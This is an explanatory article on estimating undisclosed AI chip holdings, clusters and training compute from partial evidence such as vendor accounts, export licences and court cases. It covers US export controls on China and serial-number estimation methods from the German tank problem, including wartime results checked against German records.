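# Estimating undisclosed AI chips, clusters and training runs from partial evidence

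## What is to be estimated, and from what evidence

An AI chip is a data-centre processor for training or running artificial intelligence models. Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend 910C are examples. Most large owners of AI chips do not publish how many they have, where the chips are or what they use them for. Outsiders estimate these things from partial evidence such as company accounts, export licences, court filings and satellite images.

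Export-control officials have the most immediate use for the estimates. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and ChinaTalk's newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that nobody can judge how well the restrictions work without a credible figure for China's computing power. Forecasters want the numbers because computing power is a main input to AI progress. A future international agreement on AI would also need them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the number of AI chips in use, their energy consumption and their location among the things that a verifier, the body that checks whether parties keep an agreement, could track.

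### Stocks, clusters and training runs

Analysts may estimate a stock of chips, a cluster or a training run. A stock is all the AI chips that an owner or a country holds on a given date. A cluster is a set of AI chips networked so that they can work on one job, and analysts estimate its size and location. A training run is the computation that produces or further trains one model. Its size is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication.

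The number of chips an owner has does not show how they are grouped into clusters or who uses them. An owner of 100,000 chips may keep them in one building or spread them over twenty. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset from a research group, assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, and OpenAI and Anthropic own only a small part of the chips they use. Google divides its chips among its own AI laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers, but does not disclose the proportions.

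An estimate of a country's AI computing power can change severalfold depending on whether it counts the chips its companies own or the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned more than 70%. ChinaTalk's total for China is about 14% of the same world stock. Much of the difference arises because ChinaTalk includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which Epoch AI leaves out.

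Going from a cluster to a training run takes two more unknowns, how long the run lasted and how hard the chips worked:

FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision (a coarse number format common in AI work). If 10,000 of them train a model for 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds, at 40% of their peak, the run uses about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But 2,500 chips could do the same run in 120 days, so the size of a run does not determine the size of the cluster. The larger cluster could also have spent its month on ten runs a tenth as big, or on answering users' questions, and the building would have looked much the same from outside.

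### Counting in chips or in H100-equivalents

Chips differ so much in speed that a bare count can mislead. Many estimates therefore use the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which is one H100's worth of peak operations per second. Epoch AI takes a chip's peak rate at 8-bit precision, divides it by the H100's, and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the peak rate of an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. For a chip that lacks 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit rate.

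The unit measures arithmetic speed and does not account for memory speed. It can therefore understate the usefulness of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China with slow arithmetic and unusually fast memory. By ChinaTalk's figures, China bought about 1,495,000 H20s, which equal only 224,000 H100e, or 0.15 each. But running a finished model for users often depends more on how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory than on how quickly it calculates, and ChinaTalk rates the H20 as arguably better than the H100 for this. A total in H100e is a fair guide to what a country could train, but a weaker guide to how many users it could serve.

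A stock also differs from a flow, which is the number of chips an owner acquires in a month or a year. Analysts usually estimate the stock by adding up past flows. They should then subtract chips that have failed or been scrapped, though ChinaTalk does not attempt this. They must also decide when a chip starts to count. Epoch AI mostly counts chips from the date the vendor books the revenue, when a chip may still be on its way to a server assembler and weeks or months from use.

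### US export controls since 2022

The dates of the US export controls matter to any estimate of China's chips because they determine which chips should appear in Nvidia's accounts as sales to China. Chips that Nvidia sold to China legally are included in those sales, but smuggled chips are recorded, if at all, as sales to somebody else.

According to Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2026, the first restrictions on its A100 and H100 came in August 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the general rule on October 7, 2022. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculate about as fast as the originals but exchange data with other chips more slowly. In October 2023, BIS extended the controls to those chips through *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17. Nvidia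 then designed the H20 for the Chinese market. On April 9, 2025, the government told the company that the H20 also needed a licence, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025).

Policy then loosened for a time. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have reviewed exports to China of the H200, a stronger relative of the H100, case by case since January 15, 2026, instead of presuming refusal. One condition depends on chip counts, since total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received for use in the United States.

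The latest change, which took effect on November 19, 2026, concerns rented computing power. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million points of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A chip's points are its peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is near 760 H100s. The rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had declined to enforce. The new rule is meant to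 stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments, according to the agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If they comply, BIS will have the kind of records that ChinaTalk lacked.

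### Kinds of evidence

**Marks on hardware.** Manufacturers give chips and boards identifiers, which are marks that single out one item or batch, such as serial numbers, lot codes and digital device IDs. Repairers, resellers, customs inspectors and testing laboratories see some of them. Identifiers can help to show how many items a factory made, but an owner who keeps the hardware locked away exposes none. Public estimates of AI chips have so far relied on sales data, court cases and reporting, and none appears to use serial numbers.

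Chip vendors publish accounts and sales figures every quarter, and auditors and securities law give them reason to be accurate. But the accounts record who paid the vendor, which is often a middleman rather than the chips' end user. In its report for the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia attributes 54% of revenue to three direct customers, a category that includes distributors and server makers as well as cloud companies. It breaks down revenue by where the direct customer is headquartered, and warns that the end customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere. Its figures for companies further down the supply chain are its own estimates.

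**Customs, licence and procurement records** come from governments and public buyers. Customs data miss goods that cross a border under a false description, and private buyers need not publish tenders. The law requires BIS to withhold licence data from the public, with few exceptions. One exception came in November 2026, when the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the records for AI chips bound for China. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

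Those figures count chips approved for export to China, not chips delivered there. The entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). As of its spring report, Nvidia had booked no revenue from its H200 licences. On July 14 a senior Commerce official told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Deliveries began to arrive in August, but James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Treating the approvals as chips in China that July would have overstated the total by several hundred thousand.

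**Court filings** from prosecutors and defendants often contain invoices, quantities and dates that no other public source has. They cover only schemes that investigators found and chose to pursue, and they come late. The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, in 2024, and ABC News reported that a criminal inquiry was still under way in November 2026. A single case can also change an estimate substantially. News of an alleged $2.6 billion scheme raised ChinaTalk's median estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

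**Leaks and press investigations.** Employees, traders and reporters can describe deals long before any court does. What they cover depends on who is willing to talk, and readers can rarely check the numbers. James put the H200 allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company. Licence records that came out three months later show 150,000 approved for Tencent, though that figure may include AMD chips as well as Nvidia's.

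**Satellite and power data.** Satellite operators sell images of construction sites, and utilities and planning offices hold records of grid connections. These sources show buildings, cooling equipment and electrical capacity, but analysts must infer which chips are inside and how many. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips, so a 100-megawatt site could hold about 71,000 H100s, which are rated at 700 watts each. It could also hold a different number of some other chip, or be half empty. Small sites and rented rooms in shared buildings are easy to miss, and the data centres Epoch AI has mapped contain a minority of the world's AI computing power.

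### Estimators, intervals and selective samples

An estimator is a rule for turning evidence into a number. To estimate how many sweets a jar holds, a shopkeeper can weigh the contents and divide by the weight of one sweet. Bias is error in the same direction every time. If the shopkeeper used a sweet that was lighter than average, they will overcount every jar, however often they reweigh it.

A 90% interval is a range that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. A commuter who allows 31 to 46 minutes for the trip to work has a well-calibrated interval if the trip falls outside that range about one day in ten. Epoch AI notes that the ranges for how many Nvidia chips two companies have can overlap even when one company clearly has more, because both ranges include the same uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia sold in total.

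Monte Carlo simulation gives such an interval when the answer depends on several uncertain quantities. Say the commuter walks for 5 to 10 minutes, waits for up to 12 and rides for 20 to 30, with every value in each range equally likely. A computer picks one value at random from each range, adds the three, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle result is 38.5 minutes, and cutting off the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of results leaves a range of 31 to 46. Adding the three shortest times, then the three longest, would give 25 to 52, which is too wide because a slow walk, a long wait and a slow ride seldom fall on the same day.

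Epoch AI computes its ranges by simulation. ChinaTalk also simulates some parts of its estimate, which gives China a median of 2.8 million H100e and a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. But the low and high ends of that overall range match the sums of the low and high ends for its four parts. This gives a 90% interval only if all four parts err in the same direction together. If their errors are independent, the range should be noticeably narrower.

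Simulation cannot correct a sample that was skewed from the start. A teacher who wants to know how long pupils take to reach school can draw twenty names from a hat. This is random sampling, because every pupil has the same chance of selection. Asking the twenty who came in late is selective sampling. Late pupils probably live further away, so their average journey time will be too long, and asking two hundred of them would not help. Statisticians call this error selection bias. The January 2026 export rule contains a small safeguard against it. A laboratory that checks a batch of chips may test a representative sample, and the laboratory, not the exporter, picks the sample.

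Evidence about hidden chips is nearly always selective, because large deals attract more attention than small ones and careless sellers get caught first. In an invented example, 100 large shipments carry 1,000 chips each and 900 small ones carry 50 each, for a total of 145,000 chips. Investigators find 20% of the large shipments and 2% of the small ones, which gives them 20 large and 18 small cases, with an average of 550 chips per shipment. An analyst who knew there were 1,000 shipments and multiplied by that average would estimate 550,000 chips, nearly four times the true total. An analyst who knew the two detection rates could instead divide 20 by 0.20 and 18 by 0.02 to recover the correct counts of 100 large and 900 small shipments. Nobody has published detection rates that would allow this correction for smuggled AI chips.

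## Estimating a total from a few serial numbers

An analyst can sometimes use serial numbers to estimate how many items exist without knowing the detection rates. If a factory numbers its products 1, 2, 3 and so on, an item numbered 9,600 shows that the factory has numbered at least 9,600 products. With several serial numbers, the analyst can also estimate how far the series runs beyond the highest one observed.

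Statisticians call this the German tank problem. In early 1943, analysts at the US embassy in London began to estimate German war production from markings on captured equipment, first tyres and then tanks. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) described the methods, which proved far more accurate than conventional intelligence. Leo Goodman, a statistician at the University of Chicago, then worked out the theory in papers published in 1952 and 1954. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Leo A. Goodman* (2024), the 1952 paper gave the best unbiased estimators of the total, whether or not the first number in the series is known, and a way to estimate their variance.

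### The standard estimate

Suppose a factory numbers its items from 1 to N, and an analyst who does not know N sees k of them at random. If the highest number among them is m, the best unbiased estimate of N is

m(1 + 1/k) − 1

In a hypothetical case, an analyst has 12 serial numbers, the highest of which is 9,600. The estimated total is 9,600 × 13/12 − 1 = 10,399, or about 10,400.

The formula adds an average gap to the highest serial. *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (France, 2026), a paper on robots that track smells, explains why. The 12 serials leave 9,588 unseen numbers below 9,600, in 12 gaps that average 799 numbers each, counting the gap below the lowest serial. There is no reason to expect the gap above the highest serial to be longer or shorter than the others, so the best guess for its length is also 799, which gives a total of 9,600 + 799 = 10,399. The embassy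 analysts used the same reasoning to estimate how many moulds one company used to make tank-wheel tyres. They had about 20 mould numbers, the highest was 77 and the average gap was about 3, so they estimated about 80 moulds.

Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, derive the formula by working out where the highest serial falls on average. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are C(N, k) possible samples, all equally likely. For the highest serial to be m, the sample must contain item m, and the other k − 1 items must come from the m − 1 items below it. So

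probability that the highest is m = C(m−1, k−1) / C(N, k)

The average value of the highest serial is the sum, over every m from k to N, of m times this probability. Two identities simplify the sum. The product m × C(m−1, k−1) equals k × C(m, k), and the values of C(m, k) for m from k to N add up to C(N+1, k+1). The result is

average highest serial = k × C(N+1, k+1) / C(N, k) = k(N + 1)/(k + 1)

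With 12 sightings, the highest serial is therefore on average about 12/13 of the way up the series. Replacing the average highest serial with the observed one, m, and solving for N gives the formula.

If a factory has made four items, numbered 1 to 4, and an analyst sees two of them, there are six possible pairs. Their highest numbers are 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4, for which the formula gives estimates of 2, 3.5, 3.5, 5, 5 and 5. These estimates average exactly 4, the true total. The formula is called "unbiased" because its errors cancel over all possible samples, although any single estimate may be wrong.

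The estimate depends on how many other serials there are (11 here), but not on their values. Once the highest is known to be 9,600, the rest are equally likely to be any 11 of the numbers below it, whatever N is, so their values add no information about N (*The distribution of order statistics under sampling without replacement*, 2022). In *Generalizing the German Tank Problem*, Lee and Miller (2022) tried to improve the estimate by including the second-highest serial, and found that the best weight to give it was zero. The lower serials are still worth recording because they can show that the assumptions are wrong.

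### Standard error and upper limit

The variance of the estimate is

(N − k)(N + 1) / (k(k + 2))

The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical size of the estimator's error. Using 10,399 for the unknown N gives a standard error of about 800, or 7.7% of the total. Doubling the average of the 12 serials would also give an unbiased estimate, but with a standard error of about 1,700.

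When the sample is a small part of the whole, the standard error is roughly N/k, where N is the total and k is the number of serials seen. Doubling the number of serials therefore halves the error, whereas an opinion poll needs four times as many respondents to do the same. The share of items seen hardly affects the percentage error, so twelve random serials give a standard error of about 8% whether the total is 10,000 or 10 million.

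The true total cannot be below 9,600 but could be well above 10,400, so the uncertainty is lopsided. If the total is N, the chance that 12 random serials all fall at or below 9,600 is about (9,600/N)¹². This chance drops to 5% when N is about 12,300, which gives a 95% upper limit. The general formula is

95% upper limit = m × 20^(1/k)

A limit set this way will be above the true total 95% of the time. A 90% interval that leaves out 5% at each end runs from about 9,640 to 12,300. The usual shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.645 standard errors would give 9,080 to 11,720, which includes impossible totals below the highest observed serial number.

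| Serials seen (k) | Estimate, as a multiple of the highest serial | 95% upper limit, as a multiple of the highest serial | Standard error, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 20 | 58% |
| 2 | 1.50 | 4.5 | 35% |
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.82 | 17% |
| 12 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 8% |
| 20 | 1.05 | 1.16 | 5% |
| 50 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 2% |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1% |

### When the first number is unknown

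Many series do not start at 1. A factory may begin a new model at 3,601 or 20,000. The analyst then has to estimate both ends of the series, using the spread s between the lowest and highest serials seen:

number of items = s × (k + 1)/(k − 1) − 1

Suppose the lowest of the 12 serials is 4,100. The spread is then 5,500, and the estimate is 5,500 × 13/11 − 1 = 6,499, or about 6,500. The gap argument still applies, because the 12 serials have 11 gaps between them, each containing 499 unseen numbers on average. Adding one such gap at each end gives a series that runs from 3,601 to 10,099.

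*Estimating the size of a hidden finite set* (Cheng, Eck and Crawford, 2018) gives the variance of this version, in the notation used here, as 2(N − k)(N + 1)/((k − 1)(k + 2)). That is about twice the variance for a known start. In the example, the standard error is about 740, or 11% of the total.

The two formulas give estimates of 10,400 and 6,500, and the sample can help to decide between them. If the series started at 1, the chance that the other 11 serials would all be 4,100 or higher is about (5,500/9,600)¹¹, or one in 460. An analyst should therefore conclude either that the series started later or that early items are missing from the sample.

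In a 1954 paper, Goodman tested the unknown-start formula on equipment in his own department. *Practical Techniques in Serial Number Analysis*, a blog article that reworks the paper's calculations, lists the 31 serial numbers he found on bookshelves and desks, from 83 to 2,787. The formula gives (2,787 − 83) × 32/30 − 1, or 2,883, and the university had 2,885 numbered pieces. The match was partly luck, since the standard error for a sample of that size is about 130.

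### The Bayesian version

The standard estimator comes from the frequentist school, which judges a rule by how it performs over many possible samples. Bayesian statisticians instead give a probability to every possible total. They start from a prior, which is the set of probabilities they hold before seeing any serials. They multiply each one by the likelihood, which is the chance that a given total would have produced the serials seen. Rescaling the results so that they add up to 1 gives the posterior, the updated probabilities. Simon (2023), in *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem*, gives the likelihood for k serials as

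1 / (N × (N − 1) × … × (N − k + 1)) if N is at least m, and zero otherwise

The highest serial observed rules out any smaller total, and among the remaining totals, larger ones are less likely. In Simon's worked example, the serials are 3, 14 and 15, and the prior treats every total up to 35 as equally likely. The posterior median is 19, the same as the standard estimate, and an 80% range runs from 15 to 25. The true total was 20. Raising the prior's ceiling from 35 to 70 increases the median only to 20 but the top of the range to 29.

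With 12 serial numbers, Bayesian and frequentist estimates nearly agree. A flat prior, which treats all totals as equally likely, gives a median of about 10,200, a mean of about 10,600 and a 95% upper limit of about 12,600. A prior proportional to 1/N, which gives the same weight to each doubling of the total, lowers the limit to 12,300, the same as the frequentist limit. France's paper also shows this match for a continuous scale.

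With only one or two serial numbers, the standard formula and a Bayesian estimate can disagree badly. Suppose the analyst has seen only number 9,600. The standard formula gives a total of about 19,200. Under a flat prior, the posterior probability of a total N is proportional to 1/N. The sum of 1/N over all larger totals is infinite, so the analyst must set a ceiling for the probabilities to add up to 1, and that ceiling largely determines the estimate. The median is about 31,000 with a ceiling of 100,000 and about 310,000 with a ceiling of 10 million.

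With two serial numbers, the higher of them 9,600, a flat prior produces a posterior even without a ceiling on the total. The posterior's median is about 19,200, compared with 14,400 from the standard formula, but its mean is infinite. A ceiling of 100,000 gives a mean of about 25,000, and a ceiling of 10 million gives about 67,000.

Frequentist and Bayesian estimates differ here because frequentists hold the total fixed and average over the samples it might have produced, while Bayesians hold the sample fixed and average over possible totals. The Bayesian estimate therefore depends on how much weight the prior gives to very large totals. A flat prior gives totals between 1 and 2 million ten times as much weight as totals between 100,000 and 200,000, and one or two serial numbers are too little evidence to offset this. The 1/N prior removes most of the disagreement. After a single serial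 number of 9,600, it gives a median of about 19,200 and a 95% upper limit of 192,000, both in line with the frequentist figures.

A single serial number is weak evidence of the total, but it does rule out any total below that number. *Doomsday* (2019) concludes instead that a single captured tank gives no information about the total, and says that the standard estimator has an infinite mean for one or two tanks. The infinite mean is that of the posterior under a flat prior, while the estimator's own mean and variance are finite even for one serial number. With so few serial numbers, an analyst does best to use a prior based on real knowledge, such as the most that the factory could have built, and to report how the estimate changes with the prior.

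### Gaps and multiple series

All these formulas assume one unbroken series. They estimate how many numbers the series contains, which equals the number of items only if the factory used every number.

Unused numbers make the estimate too high. German tank makers numbered each model's chassis in blocks of 100 and left the rest of a block empty when the design changed. Ruggles and Brodie describe how analysts detected these gaps from the last two digits of the serials. If factories had filled every block, each quarter of the block would have held about 25% of the sample. For the Mark II tank, the lowest quarter held 42% and the highest only 10%. If the factories always used the first 25 numbers, and those made up 42% of the total, they used about 60 numbers per block on average. A count that treated every number as used would have been about two-thirds too high. At the same rate, the 10,400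 numbers in the invented example would stand for only 6,200 items.

The gaps are larger when an authority gives each factory its own band of numbers within a shared series, as happened with German tanks. If the factories do not fill their bands, an analyst who treats the series as continuous will again overcount.

Pooling separate series that each start at 1 causes the opposite error, an underestimate. Suppose four factories each number their items from 1 to 2,600, for a total of 10,400. An analyst who pools 12 serials from all four will estimate roughly 2,600, a quarter of the actual total. Finding two different items with the same number would reveal the mistake. Estimating each series separately and adding the results avoids this error but is less precise. With three serials from each factory, the standard error of the total is about 1,300, compared with about 800 for 12 serials from a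 single series of 10,400.

If nobody has seen an item from a series, that series adds nothing to such a sum, so the total comes out too low. For this reason, the first wartime estimate of V-2 rocket production missed the test rockets, which had their own numbering series.

Analysts can check whether a series is continuous if the items also carry dates. The embassy analysts did not know at first whether Continental, Germany's largest tyre company, numbered its tyres in one run or gave each month a separate band of numbers. They compared the gaps between one month's serials and the next month's with the gaps within each month. The gaps between months varied no more than the gaps within months, so the analysts concluded that the series was continuous.

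Serial numbers on components give an estimate of how many components were made, including spares. The analysts could work from a few gearbox serials because each type of tank used only one or two unbroken gearbox series. But they had to subtract replacement gearboxes to avoid overcounting tanks.

### Samples that are not random

A sample with too many old items gives an estimate that is too low. A simulation in the blog article on Goodman's methods used a true total of 2,885 and drew 31 serials at a time, mostly from the low end of the series. Over 100 trials, the estimates averaged 1,533, and the highest was 2,266. Old items can dominate a sample even when nobody is hiding new ones, because new items take time to reach the places where analysts see them. If the factory is still producing, serials collected last year also cannot include this year's numbers.

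A sample with too many new items can make the known-start estimate too high. The highest serial can't exceed N, so the estimate can't exceed N(1 + 1/k) − 1, which with 12 serials is at most about 8% too high. There is no similar limit on how far the estimate can fall below N. The unknown-start estimate, by contrast, is too low if the serials all come from recent production or all come from early production, because in either case their spread is narrow.

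Serials that turn up in batches are a less obvious problem. If the 12 serials came from three shipments, each with four nearly consecutive numbers, the analyst has about three independent sightings, not 12. Using k = 3 raises the estimate from 10,400 to 12,800 and the upper limit from 12,300 to about 26,000. Treating such serials as independent therefore makes the estimate too low on average and the upper limit much too low. Counting the same item twice has a similar effect.

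Goodman's 1954 paper includes a test for uneven sampling. It compares the share of the sample at or below each serial number with the share that an even spread would produce, and takes the largest difference. For the university's furniture this was 0.16, and a random sample would show a difference at least that large more than 31% of the time, so he had no reason to doubt the sample. But the test often misses uneven sampling when the sample is small. In the blog article's simulation, it flagged only 33 of the 100 skewed samples, although nearly all 100 produced estimates that were far too low.

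Knowing how the items were found can help more than a test. Aircraft tyres made up almost 60% of the embassy's first sample but only about 15% of estimated production, because many of the tyres came from planes shot down over Britain. The analysts therefore separated aircraft tyres from truck tyres before judging whether each group was representative. If an analyst knows each item's chance of being found, which is rare, the correction applied earlier to smuggled shipments also works here, as Cheng and colleagues describe, and it needs no serial numbers.

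### Misread formats

The analyst also has to know which part of a serial number is the item count. Some manufacturers add a check digit, a final digit calculated from the others to catch typing errors. An analyst who mistakes it for part of the count will read item 960 as a number from 9,600 to 9,609, and the estimate will be about ten times too high. A factory code or year at the front can inflate the estimate even more.

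Ignoring a meaningful part of the serial number usually causes an undercount. If the count restarts every January and the analyst drops the digits for the year, the estimate is close to the output of the busiest year rather than the total for all years. If a manufacturer assigns serial numbers at random from a large range, the formula estimates the size of the range, which may be thousands of times the number of items.

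### Production rates from dated items

When items carry both dates and serials, the analyst can estimate output for a period by subtracting the serial reached at its start from the serial reached at its end. Suppose that four of the 12 invented items also carry these dates:

| Serial | Month made |
|---|---|
| 6,000 | March |
| 6,400 | April |
| 8,700 | June |
| 8,900 | July |

The first serial number used in April was between 6,001 and 6,400, and the last used in June was between 8,700 and 8,899. The factory therefore used between 2,301 and 2,899 numbers from April through June. The midpoint gives an estimate of about 2,600, or 870 a month.

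These bounds require only that the factory issued numbers in order and that the dates are right. The series can start at any number, and the sample need not be random. A skewed sample leaves wider gaps in some months, which makes the bounds looser but not false. Unused numbers still inflate the result.

The embassy analysts first had to decipher the two-letter codes for month and year on German tyres. Fulda, for example, represented the 12 months with the letters of "Fulda Münster", its name and the location of its head office. The analysts worked out the order of each company's month letters by sorting its tyres by serial number. With about 1,400 tyres from five companies, they could then estimate each company's output in nearly every month from 1939 to mid-1943.

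Tank chassis were marked with a year at most, so the analysts used dated parts to narrow down when a tank was assembled. Ruggles and Brodie describe a tank captured in December 1944 whose parts had inspection dates from June to October. Unless some parts were replacements, the factory probably assembled it in November.

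## How accurate serial-number estimates proved in practice

After the war, the Allies obtained production statistics from the ministry of Albert Speer, who had run German arms production. Ruggles and Brodie used these records to check the London estimates. They judged that more than 90% of the estimates they could plot against official figures were accurate enough to be useful. For tanks, tyres and trucks, the serial-number estimates were much more accurate than those of other Allied agencies. But a few estimates were wrong by a factor of about three.

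### Breaking the tyre codes

British experts had recorded the markings on about 2,000 German tyres from aircraft shot down over Britain and supply dumps captured in North Africa. They used the markings mainly to identify the makers and had too few staff to do much more. They agreed to let a few American analysts in the embassy's Economic Warfare Division study the serial numbers and dates.

The two-letter date codes let makers and dealers read a tyre's age without revealing it to the buyer. The month letter had 12 values and the year letter only a few. When the analysts had too few tyres to put a company's month letters in order by serial number, they looked for words the letters might spell. Dunlop's code was "Dunlop Arbeit" spelled backwards, from T for January to D for December, while Semperit used A to L.

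The 12 letters Continental used as month codes could be arranged to spell Braunschweig, a city where it had offices. If the months followed the order of the letters in the name, forwards or backwards, each month's tyres had a separate band of numbers, and the bands were scattered. If the tyres formed one continuous series, the code was an anagram of the name, which seemed too obscure for dealers to use without a code book. The comparison of gaps described earlier showed that the series was continuous, so the code was an anagram.

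The analysts matched the year letters to years by using tyres whose age they knew from other evidence, such as new sizes and tyres fitted to dated equipment. Some makers' output also fell sharply in 1939, when they switched to military types, and the analysts used this drop to identify the letter for that year.

The division issued its first tyre report in October 1943. The five companies whose monthly output the analysts could follow made over 70% of German tyres. For four small makers, which together made about 20%, the analysts could use only each maker's share of the sample. The sample contained about 0.3% of all the tyres made, but when the analysts re-estimated a well-covered month from a random part of its tyres, the result hardly changed. By July 1944 they had markings from more than 11,000 tyres and could track 98% of the industry.

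### Tank numbers and makers' codes

The analysts next gathered about 1,200 tank chassis numbers. Many came from captured documents, including tank log books, repair-depot records and lists of the tanks in particular units. The analysts also used spare-parts catalogues, which listed the range of chassis numbers for each model.

All tanks of one type shared a series, whoever built them. Mark I tanks had numbers up to 20,000, for example, and Mark II tanks had numbers from 20,000 to 30,000. The test of final digits described earlier for the Mark II gave these results for four types:

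| Part of the block of 100 | Mark I | Mark II | Mark III | Mark IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 37% | 42% | 30% | 29% |
| Second quarter | 28% | 33% | 27% | 30% |
| Third quarter | 17% | 15% | 23% | 30% |
| Highest quarter | 18% | 10% | 20% | 11% |

The same calculation as for the Mark II shows that factories used about 68 numbers per block for the Mark I, 83 for the Mark III and 86 for the Mark IV. Ignoring the gaps would have inflated the Mark IV total by only about a sixth.

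The analysts used the same figures to test the sample. Factories assigned the serial numbers in each block starting from the lowest, so a higher quarter of a block should not contain many more of the sampled tanks than a lower one, and none did. The analysts also checked their totals against a separate estimate from engine serial numbers.

After 1940, tank makers had to replace their names with three-letter codes for security. They changed little else, which allowed the analysts to work out which firm each code stood for. Most firms kept their distinctive nameplates. Krupp's Magdeburg works filed its name off the old plates and stamped "bqo" on them. Some firms that changed their plates kept using number bands that the analysts had already linked to them. Army inspectors also kept stamping the same personal numbers on the tanks they accepted.

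Inspectors' stamps also helped identify a maker of rocket parts. When a V-2 test rocket fell in Sweden, the analysts found the stamp of inspector 109 on its exhaust nozzle. In their files, they found the same stamp on heavy shells with the maker's code "aux". Other inspectors who had stamped "aux" ammunition had earlier stamped items with the symbol "P*". Some of those items dated from 1938, when only Polte of Magdeburg made that type of ammunition. Evidence found after the war confirmed that Polte had made the nozzle.

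In the first tank report, the analysts concluded that Germany had built no more than 14,000 tanks in all, while the accepted intelligence figure was about 40,000. They estimated production in 1942 at 3,400, against an accepted figure of about 18,000.

### Gearboxes and wheel moulds

Gearbox numbers had none of the gaps that complicated chassis numbers, so the gearbox from one new tank could update an estimate almost as well as a large sample of chassis numbers. By January 1945, the analysts knew how many Mark V (Panther) tanks Germany had built in November 1944.

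Shortly before the Normandy landings, army intelligence heard rumours that Germany was building Panther tanks in large numbers. British and American forces had captured only one, and the Soviet Union had supplied another. Each tank had 32 road wheels with rubber tyres, and each tyre showed the number of its mould.

All the tyres on the Soviet-supplied tank, which probably dated from March 1943, came from one plant. Their mould numbers ran from 1 to 9, and each number appeared at least three times, so the plant almost certainly had nine moulds. The other tank dated from about February 1944, and its tyres came from three companies. One of these companies alone had about 80 moulds, by the estimate described earlier.

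The analysts estimated tank production from the number of moulds in two ways. They asked British manufacturers how many tyres a mould could produce, then allowed for replacement wheels. They also compared the number of moulds for other tank types with the estimated output of those tanks. Both methods gave about 270 Panthers a month by February 1944, assuming the moulds were working at capacity. The actual figure was 276. The close match was partly luck, because the calculation relied on British production rates and a guess about spare wheels. But the analysts had correctly warned that Allied troops would meet far more Panthers than they expected.

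### Results against German records

The table compares the main estimates with the figures Ruggles and Brodie obtained after the war. A plus sign means the estimate was too high.

| Item and period | Serial-number estimate | Actual | Error | Other Allied estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks per month, June 1940 | 169 | 122 | +39% | 1,000 |
| Tanks per month, June 1941 | 244 | 271 | −10% | 1,550 |
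| Tanks per month, August 1942 | 327 | 342 | −4% | 1,550 |
| Panthers, February 1944 | 270 | 276 | −2% | – |
| Tyres per month, early 1943 | 175,500 | 186,100 | −6% | 900,000 to 1,200,000 |
| Half-tracks, 1941–44 | 48,900 | 52,691 | −7% | – |
| Trucks, 1942 | 97,300 | 79,827 | +22% | about 200,000 |
| Assault guns, 1942 | – | – | −71% | – |
| Assault guns, 1943 | – | – | −62% | – |
| Flying bombs, June–July 1944 | 18,000 | at most about 6,000 | at least +200% | – |
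| V-2 rockets, to 15 September 1944 | 670 | 1,900 | −65% | – |
| V-2 rockets, September 1944 to February 1945 | 3,530 | 3,300 | +7% | – |

Scientific American's *How math helped the Allies win World War II* reproduces the three monthly tank figures and credits them to the rule of adding an average gap to the highest serial number. Ruggles and Brodie describe that rule only for wheel moulds. The tank figures also depended on correcting for unused numbers and checking against components, so their accuracy tests the whole investigation rather than the formula alone.

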